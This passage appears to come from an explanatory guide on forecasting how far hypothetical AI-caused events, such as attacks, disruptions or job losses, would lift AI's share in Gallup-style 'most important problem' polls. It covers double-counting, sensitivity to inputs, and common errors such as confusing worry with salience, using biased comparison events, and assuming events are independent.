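Counting each year only by its worst event removes two of the ten percentage points for disruption and ten of the 40 for replication. The total barely changes in this example, because AI would have become the top concern in few of the removed years anyway. But if every event were certain to make AI the top concern, adding the separate chances would give 58% instead of the correct figure of about 46%.

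The forecast for job losses should cover everything else that might happen in a year with such losses, except a deadly attack. Attacks have their own row, so including them here would count them twice. Adding this total to the crowd's estimate on Metaculus would also count every event twice, because forecasters there presumably allowed for attacks and layoffs too.

More than half of the 1.3% comes from job losses, which have only a 6% chance of happening. McCaslin and colleagues use a similar measure called *value of information*. It scores a question by how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief, so a shocking but very improbable event scores low. With the invented numbers, studying how people assign blame for layoffs would be more useful than refining the forecast for an attack. If the chance of an attack were 10% instead of 2%, the attack would contribute more than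 job losses.

### Which inputs matter most

The most important unknown in AI's chance of taking first place is its share of the extra mentions. If that share were certain to be 65% after a deadly attack, the chance would rise from 7.5% to 30%. If there were certain to be 50 extra mentions, the chance would rise to 25%. The half-life matters only because a short one gives the monthly poll less time to record the peak.

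This table shows how changing one input at a time affects how long AI stays at the top, starting from the worked example, where it led for 3.1 weeks.

| Input | Lower value | Weeks in first place | Higher value | Weeks in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak (30%) | 25% | 0 | 35% | 6.4 |
| Government's share (26%) | 22% | 6.9 | 32% | 0 |
| Half-life (13 weeks) | 4 weeks | 1.0 | 26 weeks | 6.3 |
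| Lasting rise (3 points) | 0 points | 2.8 | 10 points | 4.4 |

Whether AI would lead, and for how long, depends mostly on the gap between AI's peak share and the government's share. The government's share ranged from 25% to 32% in 2026, and that difference alone could decide whether AI led for about a month or never. The lasting rise in AI's share hardly affects this forecast, but it is the most important input for forecasting AI's share two years later.

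People who disagree with the result can keep the forecast's structure and put in their own numbers, as *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests. Two forecasters who get 2% and 20% for the same attack will usually find that they differ on one input, most probably whom the public would blame.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to treat concern about an issue as a measure of its salience. The Spanish CIS survey measured both in the same week. 74% of respondents said they were very or fairly worried about climate change, but only 3.8% named it among the country's three main problems. For Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 70% were at least fairly worried, and 1.6% named wars in general as a national problem. Even if a poll found that nine in ten Americans feared an AI attack, almost any share in Gallup's table would still be possible.

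Forecasters also use September 11 and COVID-19 as comparisons because they are memorable. Their peaks average about 45%. Adding the 2001 energy shortage, the oil spill, the 2015 attacks, Katrina, the failed airliner bombing and Ebola lowers the median to 17%. That is still too high for a typical event because the list omits the blackouts, hacks and storms that hardly anybody named.

How Gallup groups answers can affect the results as much as what people think. In October 2001, 46% of respondents named terrorism, but the share rises to 64% if it includes war and national security, as Gallup once reported it. The 17-point rise after the oil spill was the second largest of its decade only because Gallup did not count energy as one category in May 2001, when energy answers together rose 18 points. After a power cut caused by AI, people might variously name "AI", "the power grid" or "cyberattacks".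 A forecaster who looked only at the technology category could conclude that nobody cared, while one who added up every related answer could call AI the top concern even though no single category had led.

The last error is to treat a series of events as independent. Suppose the chance of an AI-run disruption is 10% in each half of a year (again an invented figure). If the two halves are independent, the chance of a disruption in both is 1%. But criminals copy methods that work, and the same flaw may exist in thousands of systems. If a disruption in the first half raises the chance of one in the second to 40%, the chance of both is 4%.

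The public's responses can also build on each other. If two attacks four weeks apart each added 15 points to AI's share, and each increase halved every four weeks, AI would reach 23.5% after the second attack, compared with a peak of 16% after either one alone. Responses to mass shootings suggest that the second attack might add less than this, though the later waves of COVID-19 suggest that people wouldn't necessarily stop reacting.
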